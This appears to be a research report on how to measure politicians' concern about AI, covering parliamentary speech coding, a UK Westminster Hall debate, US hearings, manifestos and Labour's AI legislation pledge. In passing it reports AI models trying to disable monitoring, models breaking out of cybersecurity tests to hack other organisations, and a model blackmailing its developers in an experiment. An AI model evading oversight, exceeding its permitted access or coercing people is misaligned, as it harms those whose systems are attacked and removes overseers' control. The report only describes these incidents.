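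The model and the lead human coder agreed on relevance for 97.8% of the 538 speeches they both coded, with a kappa of 0.947. Precision was 96.9% and recall 95.7%. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.679. F1 scores for identifying threats, opportunities and proposed responses were between 0.83 and 0.89 across the two sets. These are good results for coding in many languages, but they don't cover speeches that the dictionaries missed.

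Attention rose over the period, with the dictionaries matching 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Both figures predate the model's filtering, so they include false matches and speeches about other kinds of automation. Among the matched speeches, the share about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two shares suggests that speeches about AI and work tripled from about 0.19% of all speeches to about 0.57%, which is still only one speech in 175.

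The party families devoted similar amounts of attention to AI and work. Liberal parties talked about it most, and green and radical-left parties least, but the margins of error overlapped. Their views were much further apart:

| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Most common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% of speeches | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
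| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Even split between regulation and investment |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Investment and support for adoption |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats, radical right | Around a third | 80–86% | Investment and support for adoption |

The percentages are estimates for speeches that took a clear view. They can add up to more than 100% because one speech may describe both a threat and an opportunity. The radical left was the party family most worried about AI and work, but counting mentions alone would have ranked it among the least interested.

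The social democrats' middle position is an average of two kinds of speech. Their speakers generally asked for regulation when they described a threat and overwhelmingly asked for investment when they described an opportunity. Radical-right speakers talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, which is more surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. A party's speeches may therefore be a poor guide to what its voters worry about.

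Across all parties, 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed involved investment or support for adopting AI. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out only 2.3%. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the more worried about AI, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards presenting it as an opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg warn against relying too much on national rankings, because parliaments and their transcripts differ between countries.

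Members of governing parties were somewhat more optimistic about AI than members of opposition parties, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. They more often called AI an opportunity and favoured investment, while opposition speakers emphasised threats and regulation more. The comparison can't show that taking office makes politicians more optimistic. If taking office does have this effect, a party could sound less worried after winning an election even if none of its members had changed their minds.

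The labels in a study like this can cover unexpected views. When the researchers grouped the speeches about threats by subject, 53.1% of the content concerned lost jobs and income, but 14.8% was about falling behind in the AI economy. A speaker who thinks their country is adopting AI too slowly therefore appears under "threat" alongside one who wants to slow it down. The largest subject under regulation and restriction was copyright and protection for creative workers and the media, at 36.1%, while oversight of algorithms at work made up 13.0%. These groupings were exploratory and the researchers didn't use them in their statistical tests, but they are still a good reason not to treat support for "regulation" in such data as a wish to restrict the most powerful AI systems.

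The study covered only speeches about AI and work, so it doesn't measure how often politicians raise catastrophic AI risk. A speech about human extinction that never mentioned jobs could have been among the 19,411 candidates, but the model would have discarded it as off topic, as it did about 14,000 others. Chueri and Törnberg plan to release their data and code on publication. A study of catastrophic risk could sensibly start with the same candidates and would need only new coding instructions. Writing those instructions would be the hard part, as one debate shows.

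### One debate, counted several ways

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, a second chamber for Commons debates where a minister replies and MPs don't vote. Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes Hansard, has the transcript. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate with help from the campaign group PauseAI, defined the subject as AI's potential to directly harm or kill people. His examples were autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats and systems escaping human control.

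Twenty MPs spoke, excluding the chair. The count that follows comes from a single reading of the transcript for this report, and another reader could reasonably disagree with parts of it.

Nineteen of the twenty treated at least one harm from AI as real. The twentieth, Adnan Hussain, intervened to say that innovation and safety were not opposites and didn't name a harm. Despite Mohamed's definition, most of the nineteen talked about other things. Danny Chambers said that chatbots were giving people with eating disorders advice on losing weight. Jim Shannon described scammers who clone the voices of relatives, and Chris Evans said that AI companies were training their systems on pirated novels. Mark Sewards explained why he had shut down an AI copy of himself that he had built for constituents.

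Three MPs clearly raised human extinction or AI escaping human control. Mohamed said that AI might end our species. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru described tests in which a model had tried to disable its monitoring, and called for a global ban on superintelligence until people could understand and control it. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, acknowledged that others had raised existential risk, then said it was naive to expect hostile states to follow international protocols on AI.

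Kanishka Narayan, the minister, counts as a fourth if the definition includes weapons of mass destruction, because he said that government testing had helped AI companies strengthen their safeguards in areas including biological weapons. He didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

Five other MPs made remarks that a coder could put on either side of the line:

- Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, was worried that technologies which "appear to be able to self-replicate" were going into military hardware before anyone fully understood them. She added that you didn't have to be a catastrophist to worry.
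- Ayoub Khan, an independent, named artificial general intelligence as one of the greatest risks to society and spoke of depending on technology that "we cannot control". He spent most of his speech on misinformation.
- Shockat Adam, another independent, regretted the defeat of a California bill meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. He ended by saying that humanity depended on better regulation, but much of his speech was about bias and deepfakes.
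- Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP, wanted people to stay in control of the technology "rather than ending up with the technology controlling us". He could have meant rogue AI, or the power of the companies he had just criticised.
- Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, listed superintelligence among the subjects she hadn't got to.

Coders must decide separately which speakers endorsed the concern. Mohamed and Lake clearly did. Spencer only reported other people's concern and rejected one solution to it, which a hurried coder might mistake for rejecting the risk itself. Narayan also counts here as only reporting, because he described the government's work without saying how worried he was. The five ambiguous speakers all count as endorsing whatever danger they meant. Collins is the weakest case, but she asked what the government was doing about "these threats".

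| What counts as a mention | Speakers | Endorse the concern | Only report it | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm from AI | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction or loss of control, stated clearly | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The above, plus weapons of mass destruction | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The above, plus ambiguous remarks | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Of the speakers, 95% raised AI risk, but 15% to 45% raised catastrophic risk, depending on the definition. Those who raised catastrophic risk make up about 0.5% to 1.4% of all 650 MPs.

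A keyword search for "extinction" would find only Mohamed's speech. Adding "existential" and "superintelligence" would bring in Lake, Spencer and Collins, for a total of four. The table also has four speakers when weapons of mass destruction count, but it includes Narayan instead of Collins. Because two methods can produce the same total from different speeches, a check against human coding has to compare individual speeches.

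The unit of counting also affects the result. The twenty MPs made 16 speeches and several interventions, which the transcript divides into 37 turns. Interventions split Mohamed's opening speech into six of those turns, at least three of which mention catastrophic risk. A researcher counting turns would therefore record as many mentions from Mohamed alone as a researcher counting speakers would record for the whole debate. Under the AI Index's rule, the whole 90-minute debate would add at most one mention to the UK's total. Chueri and Törnberg's coding rules would include Mohamed's speech, because he said that AI threatened up to 8 million UK jobs, but would exclude Lake's, which was almost entirely about the dangers of advanced AI and never mentioned work.

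### Who gets to speak

The twenty MPs in Westminster Hall were about 3% of the House of Commons and far from a random sample. MPs who want to lead a debate there on a Tuesday or Wednesday generally enter a ballot. Entering to talk about AI safety is a sign of interest, but the winners are chosen by chance, so the date of a debate is weak evidence that interest was unusually high that week. Hansard doesn't record unsuccessful entries, even if an MP has entered ten times.

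Once a debate is on the timetable, other backbenchers decide for themselves whether to come. Ten of the speakers were Labour, four were independents and three were Liberal Democrats. The Democratic Unionist Party, Plaid Cymru and the Conservatives had one each. The only Conservative was Spencer, who was there to respond for his party. A table of results by party would show that 100% of Conservative speakers raised catastrophic risk, but a percentage based on one speaker is uninformative. Independents made up a fifth of the speakers but held a tiny share of the seats. They may also be hard to include in comparisons between parties. Chueri and Törnberg could assign a party family to 85.5% of their speeches about AI and work, but independents don't belong to any of their seven families.

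Some members speak in many debates. Shannon told the chamber that he knew very little about AI and that technology was over his head in many ways, and the minister joked about how reliably he turned up. If Shannon speaks in five debates on AI in a year, that may reflect how often he speaks more than how much he cares about AI. Dividing the number of speeches a member makes about AI by their total number of speeches would help correct for this.

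Even members who get to speak can't cover everything they want to. The chair, Dawn Butler, allowed backbenchers three minutes each. The twelve who followed Mohamed shared 38 minutes, while the three frontbenchers shared 24, including interruptions. Russell said she would have liked to discuss AI and women's health but had to stop. Mohamed, who had more time than anyone, said at the end that he hadn't been able to cover military uses. So when an MP leaves catastrophic risk out of a three-minute speech, we can infer only that they gave other topics priority.

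Frontbenchers have the opposite problem, because they have to respond to whatever others bring up. Collins mentioned superintelligence because Mohamed had, and Spencer was summarising other people's speeches when he mentioned existential risk. Narayan spent much of his reply answering colleagues by name. Leaving out all three reduces the number of speakers raising catastrophic risk from nine to six on the broadest definition, and from four to two when only clear statements count.

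Frontbench duties could also explain part of the gap between governing and opposition parties in Chueri and Törnberg's data. They left out ministers' speeches only when they couldn't link the minister to a party, so their governing-party figures include people whose job is to promote government policy. Narayan began his reply with growth and investment before turning to safety. By contrast, two Labour backbenchers called for government action: Anneliese Dodds pressed him for a date for an AI bill, and Duncan-Jordan wanted a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI. A Labour average would hide these differences. Comparing ministers with their own backbenchers would show how much of the governing parties' optimism comes from ministers' duties.

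In many parliaments, parties have more control over who speaks. Parliamentary groups in Germany's Bundestag receive speaking time roughly in proportion to their seats and choose who uses it. In the US House of Representatives, the managers on each side of a bill usually control the time for general debate and share it with colleagues. A member who wants to warn about AI may therefore need approval from a colleague who does not want the subject raised.

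The political scientists Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin developed a theory of when party leaders control who speaks, most fully in *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate* (2015). Leaders want voters to hear a consistent message, because public disagreement damages the party's reputation. Individual members sometimes benefit from disagreeing, for example when the party line is unpopular in their area. How leaders balance the two depends largely on the electoral system. Where people vote for a local candidate, as in the UK, a member with an independent reputation may hold a seat the party would otherwise lose, so leaders have a reason to tolerate dissent in debates. Where people vote mainly for a party list, the party gains little from a rebel's personal popularity, so leaders prefer to give speaking time to loyal members or take it themselves. Proksch and Slapin's comparison of Germany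 and the UK broadly fits this theory, as disagreement with the leadership kept German members out of debates more than it did British ones.

Suppose 5% of the members in each country are seriously worried about catastrophic AI risk and no party leader wants to discuss it. The theory predicts that the worried members will appear in the British transcripts and be largely missing from the German ones. A researcher comparing the two would wrongly conclude that British politicians were more worried, when the countries differed only in who got to speak. For the same reason, a British backbencher's speech is fairly good evidence of that member's own position but weak evidence of the party's. A Bundestag speech is better evidence of the party's position, and a German member's silence may only mean that the party chose someone else to speak.

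This affects comparisons like Chueri and Törnberg's, since many of the countries they studied elect their parliaments from party lists. Their statistical model accounts for each country's and party's usual level of worry or optimism, but it can't account for speeches that dissenters never had the chance to make. The close agreement between radical-right and mainstream conservative parties, for instance, describes only the members who spoke, and others in those parties may have been more worried about jobs.

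The theory may apply less to AI than to older subjects. Party leaders have little reason to silence a member when the party has no settled position to contradict, and they have little at stake in a thinly attended debate without a vote. Both conditions could change. If German parties adopt firm positions on AI, the theory predicts that dissenting views will become rarer in Bundestag debates even if no member changes their mind.

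## Committee hearings

In the US Congress, committee chairs come from the majority party and decide which hearings take place. A chair controls the committee's agenda, can usually subpoena witnesses and documents, and decides which bills reach a vote, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). The number of hearings on AI therefore mostly reflects the priorities of chairs and their party leaders, and is a poor measure of how worried other members are about AI.

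### Who can call a hearing

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and hacked into other organisations' systems. Nineteen House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, on 10 August to schedule open hearings with the companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. They wanted Congress to act before such an incident led to "a much larger catastrophe", as MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported.

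The 19 members had to ask for a hearing because members of the minority can't convene one or compel anyone to attend, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Johnson's spokesman didn't respond to requests for comment, and no House hearing with Altman or Amodei appears to have followed by early December, so a count of hearings would miss the members' concern. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Punchbowl News still listed questioning the two men among the things the party would want to do with its majority (quoted in Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*).

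Counting signatures would pick it up, but the total depends on which letter is counted. Casar and his colleagues also wrote to both companies that day. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, although MeriTalk gives 23. Counting the members who spoke up about the incidents would require comparing the lists of names.

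The number of hearings could soon rise sharply even if no member's views change. Democrats take over the committees on 3 January 2027, and National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* expects them to hold hearings on AI safety incidents, model testing and developers' liability. Sen. Maggie Hassan, who is likely to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety. More hearings wouldn't necessarily lead to more laws, though. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicts that little major legislation will become law while Donald Trump is president.

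Some of the new hearings will concern AI companies but not the dangers of AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what Democrats say they will investigate, with separate categories for AI companies, Nvidia and chips, and data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has promised to investigate "business malfeasance" at Nvidia and abuse of power at the Commerce Department. A keyword search for AI would probably match a hearing on either topic.

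Chairs also decide which members take part. On 1 December 2026 the leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath for nearly 12 hours about American chips that had ended up in China. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the only members in the room were the two chairs and the senior Democrat from each committee. The House Intelligence Committee had been due to join them, but its senior Democrat said that its Republican chair had excluded it. If the committees publish the transcript as planned, the silence of their other members won't be evidence that they lack interest in the issue, because they weren't there.

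Members of the minority can still organise their own events. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, hosted a hearing on AI as co-chair of the Monopoly Busters Caucus and said there that even the heads of AI companies believed the technology could lead to human extinction (News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*). A caucus is an informal group of members, so a researcher who collects only committee transcripts would probably miss her remark.

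The power to subpoena helps committees get companies to testify, though it doesn't always work. In October 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to New York City Council about the risks of AI. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was subpoenaed but did not appear.

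### Members' words and witnesses' words

Researchers have to separate what members said in a hearing from what witnesses said. Members' opening statements are usually prepared in advance and are good evidence of a public position, but often only the chair and the senior minority member give one. Questions come from more members and show how each chose to use their few minutes, but they are harder to interpret, because a member may ask about a danger out of worry, out of curiosity or to make the witness look foolish. Testimony is evidence of the witness's views, and shows only that someone on the committee wanted that witness there, perhaps to argue with them.

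An exchange from a House hearing on 25 June 2025 shows the problem with mixing these up. Rep. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told a witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony "makes clear" that artificial superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She then asked whether authoritarian states might lose control of their systems, and whether loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quotes the exchange.

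Beall, a witness, made the claim about existential threats. A researcher who attributes everything in the hearing record to the committee could count the claim three times, in Beall's written statement, in his spoken summary and in Tokuda's question. Of the two, only Tokuda is an elected politician, and she was repeating Beall. If the researcher then scored the whole committee as concerned, that would include members who never mentioned the subject.

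Tokuda's phrase "makes clear" implies that she accepts Beall's point, so a coder could reasonably record that point as her position. Her two questions show attention to loss of control, but she didn't say how likely she thought it was.

Counting witnesses' sentences can greatly distort a measure of members' attention because witnesses do so much of the talking. If 80 of the witnesses' 1,000 sentences in a hearing and 10 of the members' 800 are about catastrophic risk, the share is 5% for the whole transcript but 1.25% for members alone.

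CoCoHD, a dataset of congressional hearings built by Hiray and colleagues, makes it easier to separate members' words from witnesses'. For each hearing, it lists the witnesses, the members who spoke, how many times each member spoke, and who wrote the prepared statements. A researcher could use it to remove the witnesses' statements, identify which members spoke, and compare their words with what they said at other hearings. The dataset covers 86 committees and standardizes their names, so that "Government Reform and Oversight" and "Oversight and Government Reform" count as one committee. Researchers can also divide the number of hearings on AI by the dataset's total to find AI's share of all hearings.

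Counting how often a member spoke doesn't show whether they were asking a question, making a speech or asking for order. Transcripts average 1,810 sentences, so most people couldn't read hundreds of them, and automatically separating the speakers is unreliable. The data also stop before the hearing with Tokuda and Beall, although the team released its collection code so that others can add newer transcripts.

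### How much senators borrow from industry

Witnesses' words could affect what members say later. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this effect in six hearings on AI oversight. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, held the hearings in 2023 and 2024. They included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony.

Leach concludes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the size of the majority depends on who counts. Her text puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen participants, whereas her appendix lists all 21 witnesses:

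| Witnesses' background in Leach's appendix | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry, past or present, combined with research, or formerly in industry | 5 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Academia, without a listed industry role | 4 |
| State government | 1 |

Industry's share is 38% on the narrow definition and 62% on the broad one. The broad definition includes William Saunders, who had left OpenAI when he appeared at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives", although former employees may well not share their company's views.

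Leach marked passages of testimony one to six lines long and grouped them into themes, noting the assumptions that speakers shared. She looked particularly for those that rested on the industry's account of the public interest. She describes three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it are serving American values. In her view, industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators adopted them, which made strict regulation seem impossible or un-American.

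Leach's best evidence concerns the benefits of AI. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the next one, Blumenthal gave the same two examples among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. The order fits Leach's argument, but cancer and climate change are such common examples that Blumenthal could have got them elsewhere.

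Leach's quotations don't show that senators got the ideas of AI's inevitability and its link to American values from industry, though they may have done so elsewhere. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, then says that Sen. Cory Booker "invokes the same metaphor", but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. She also writes that senators took up the link between AI and American values after industry representatives had laid it out. Her example is Sen. Chris Coons, who spoke at the first hearing, but the witness she quotes most fully on that link, Rijul Gupta, appeared at the fifth.

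Her reading of some passages is also open to dispute. When Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", Leach took him to be unwilling to consider slowing the technology down. He could have been predicting what companies would do. At the same hearing, the subcommittee heard testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

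Leach coded the material alone and reports no check by a second person, who might have put Blumenthal's remark under a different theme or under none. She illustrates each theme with selected quotations instead of counting how often it came up, so a reader can't tell whether most senators shared these assumptions. Her themes also don't measure concern. She quotes Altman's fear that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" and Blumenthal's belief that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but both appear in her discussion of inevitability. A study of attention to catastrophic risk would have counted the same passages as signs of worry.

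An earlier analysis covered more hearings in less depth. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) announced the results of a topic model run on 28 AI hearings from 2023. Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labour. Ruth Whittaker, who wrote the study, said that lawmakers began the year talking about a new federal agency for AI and ended it looking at specific harms in each sector.

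Chamber of Progress is a technology industry coalition with corporate partners, though it says they have no vote or veto over its positions. Whittaker's conclusion suits companies that don't want a new regulator. IBM's witness had asked senators that May for rules on particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". The trend could be real, but it could also reflect which committees held hearings late in the year, since a committee that oversees banks or hospitals will naturally talk about them. The party differences describe 2023, before the events that led to the letter to Johnson, and shouldn't be read as the parties' current views.

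### Three theories of what hearings are for

How much a member's question reveals depends partly on why committees hold hearings. In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) describe three theories from political science and derive what each predicts. The table's first column names the writer they associate with each theory.

| Theory | Purpose of a hearing | What the transcript should contain | Where testimony should affect a bill |
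|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Krehbiel) | To gain knowledge that the chamber lacks | Technical questions, and deference to specialists | Technical provisions |
| Position-taking (Mayhew) | To show voters where members stand | Fixed positions, and witnesses who provide quotable support | Symbolic provisions, if any |
| Deliberation (Habermas) | To reason together | Speakers who build on each other's arguments | How the bill defines a problem and its solution |

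Tokuda's questions fit any of the three explanations of what hearings are for. If hearings are for gathering information, she may have asked about loss of control because she didn't know the answer. If they are for taking positions, she was telling voters that she took the danger seriously, whatever she believed privately. If members deliberate, Beall may have changed Tokuda's mind that day, and a transcript from the previous month would have been a poor guide to her views.

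Bosley and colleagues tested the theories on a bill about nuclear waste, introduced in the House in 2017. They compared its text before and after a hearing and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, group the edits into nine changes. The model then decided which of the hearing's 112 speeches were relevant to each change. It scored every relevant pair of speech and change from 0 to 3 on how early the speech raised the idea, how much it added to the discussion and how closely it matched the new text. Multiplying the scores gave each pair an influence weight:

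influence weight = how early × how much it added × how closely it matched

Two pairs reached the maximum of 27. The model classified 96 of 1,008 possible pairs as relevant, and all 96 concerned technical changes, as the information theory predicts. When a speech matched a change, the most common link, at 55%, was a description of the problem that the bill then adopted. Only one speech supplied nearly word-for-word text. The researchers see this as support for the deliberation theory and find no support for position-taking.

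The nine changes were a weak test of the position-taking theory. Only one was symbolic, and it deleted two non-binding statements. None involved dividing up money or power, where the researchers would expect party loyalties to matter most. The scores also measure only how closely a speech resembles a change, so a high score can't show that the speech caused the change, since the drafters may already have had the idea.

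The results contain errors that a human check would probably have caught. The method was supposed to measure the influence of outside witnesses, but it also ranks Rep. Darrell Issa, whom the paper describes as a California representative in one place and a safety advocate in another. The same confusion of members with witnesses inflates measured concern about AI. The paper also reports that 14 pairs scored at least 2 on all three scales, but it gives four of them weights of 6 or 7, below the minimum possible weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The researchers say they still need to compare the model's scores with human experts' scores.

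Their study doesn't cover AI, and the method would be hard to apply to the hearings that Leach studied. It requires two versions of a bill with a hearing in between, whereas those hearings were about broad topics such as journalism and election deepfakes. If Congress starts revising AI bills in committee, researchers could apply the method for only 5 to 10 cents per bill and hearing, and put most of their effort into checking it.

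### The China committee hearing of June 2025

Tokuda's exchange with Beall took place at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing attracted attention because several members from both parties discussed advanced AI in unusual detail. Besides playing his clip from *The Matrix*, Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. He was also working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. His statement and the bill make it easier to read his warning about a rogue AI army as a real concern about control of AI.

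Transformer picked out five other members:

- Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".
- Neal Dunn, a Republican, mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed its developers.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about the risks of AI systems that automate AI research.
- Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for outside checks on whether companies met safety standards.
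- Seth Moulton, a Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what America's adversaries might do with AI.

A coder would have to treat each of these remarks differently. Johnson was guessing at his colleagues' feelings, so his remark shouldn't count as several members expressing fear. Moulton worried about other countries misusing AI, which could be catastrophic but is different from losing control of it. Dunn and Moran raised subjects closely related to loss of control, though short summaries of their remarks don't show their positions.

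The newsletter's author thought that Washington finally seemed to be taking AGI seriously and that such a hearing would have been "unthinkable just months ago". He also cited recent essays by Sen. Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg, a former transport secretary, as signs of a wider shift. But he remembered a similar burst of interest in spring 2023 and admitted that his optimism might be "wishful thinking". Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which counts against the idea that legislators had become more worried about the technology.

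One hearing would be weak evidence of a change in Congress even without the moratorium. The seven members, counting Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, made up 1.6% of the House, and the newsletter chose their most striking remarks. They sat on a committee on the threat from China, so they were probably more interested in national security than the average member. The subject also made AGI easy to raise, since members could present it as a weapon that a rival might build first and not have to support limits on American companies. Beall had also just warned them about the dangers of superintelligence, so some may have been reacting to him.

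Fourteen months later, the 19 Democrats who wrote to Johnson complained that Congress had "so far completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. They were in opposition and had reason to be harsh, but their complaint doesn't fit well with the idea that Congress had started paying attention to AI risk in June 2025. A better test would be whether the seven members still brought up the loss of control in hearings on other subjects, with other witnesses.

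## Manifestos, government statements and bills

Manifestos, ministers' answers and laws mostly show what a party or government has committed itself to, because many politicians have agreed on them or have to defend them.

### How researchers code manifestos

The best-known data on manifestos come from a group of political scientists now called the Manifesto Project. Its members have collected and coded election programmes since 1979 to estimate parties' policy preferences, as Volkens (2002) explains in *Manifesto Coding Instructions*. The method has three steps:

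1. A coder cuts the manifesto into "quasi-sentences", each of which makes one statement. "We will build data centres and regulate the companies that use them" is one sentence but two quasi-sentences.
2. The coder assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, such as "Market Regulation" or "Law and Order", or marks it as fitting none of them.
3. The researcher divides the number of quasi-sentences in each category by the total, and reads the result as the priority the party gives that subject.

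None of the 56 categories is for AI. The closest is number 411, "Technology and Infrastructure", which also covers transport, communications and the modernisation of industry. In an invented example, a party publishes two successive manifestos of 1,000 quasi-sentences each. The first has 40 quasi-sentences in this category, including 10 about AI, and the second has 60, including two about AI. The category's share rises from 4% to 6% while AI's share falls from 1% to 0.2%.

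Warnings about AI are even harder to find, because category 411 is for statements in favour of technology. A coder might put a warning under market regulation, law and order, or no category. In 2024 Labour promised, in a single sentence, to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. A coder would probably put the first promise under market regulation, alongside promises about water companies and energy bills, and the second under law and order. Readers then couldn't tell from the published percentages that Labour had mentioned AI.

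Researchers interested in AI therefore have to analyse the text itself. The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger did this for digital policy in a 2019 study of manifestos from eight Western European countries. Digital policy is much broader than AI risk, since it includes subjects such as broadband and online public services.

### Why a larger share might mean a higher priority

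The case for inferring parties' priorities from percentages rests on salience theory, which David Robertson, Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that parties seldom take opposite sides on the same question. All parties want less crime, for example, so they compete by talking more about the subjects that help them. In 1996, John Petrocik set out the related idea of issue ownership, in which voters trust some parties more than others to handle a particular problem, and each party tries to make the election about the problems it "owns".

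If these theories are right, a manifesto shows what a party wants voters to think about, which may differ from what worries its leaders most. No party has a long record of dealing with AI risk, and few voters in the US poll that Jain reported put AI among their top issues. So even a party whose leaders were very worried about AI risk would have little to gain from a long passage about it.

Salience theory fits AI badly in one respect, because parties do disagree about what to do, as Chueri and Törnberg found in debates on AI and work. Party programmes from 2024 also differ more in their proposals than in the space they give to AI:

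- **Labour** promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", in the words Hansen quotes in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*.
- **The UK Liberal Democrats** promised a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework for artificial intelligence".
- **The US Republicans** promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said "hinders AI Innovation", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

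Labour's promise is the most closely related of the three to catastrophic AI risk because it concerns the most powerful models, which are usually the main worry of people concerned about mass harm. But Labour didn't say which harms it meant. The Liberal Democrats' framework would cover all kinds of AI. The Republicans didn't mention powerful models, although the order they wanted to repeal had required the developers of such models to share safety test results with the government.

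Percentages would hide most of this and could give the wrong ranking. The Republican platform was 16 pages long and Labour's manifesto was well over 100, so a sentence about AI makes up a much larger share of the Republican text.

### What became of Labour's pledge

Labour won a large majority in the July 2024 election, which should have made its pledge easier to keep. In a 2017 comparison of 12 countries, Robert Thomson and colleagues found that single-party governments were more likely than coalitions to fulfil their election pledges.

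The wording was weaker in that month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for laws. Ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and they listed no AI bill. In January 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted the manifesto to Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, and asked why the government had not even published a consultation. She pointed to existing regulators and added, "We do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later the government told the Lords that it would "legislate where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

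When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in May where the AI bill was, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied instead that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan (Westminster Brief).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and kept Narayan in charge of AI. That autumn Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which is almost what the government had said in February. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans.

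In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven of whose 11 members are Labour MPs, concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to stop a company deploying a model. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a new regulator to enforce it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. On 30 November other MPs asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill, and he indicated that countries should agree on common principles first. The government still has no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

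Nearly two and a half years after the election, a researcher could reasonably record the pledge as broken, or as late because Labour has until 2029 to keep it. A researcher could also defend "partly kept". In October ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause in the same bill would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. If she is right, Labour could get some of the powers it promised through a bill that doesn't have AI in its title. Burnham accepts that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

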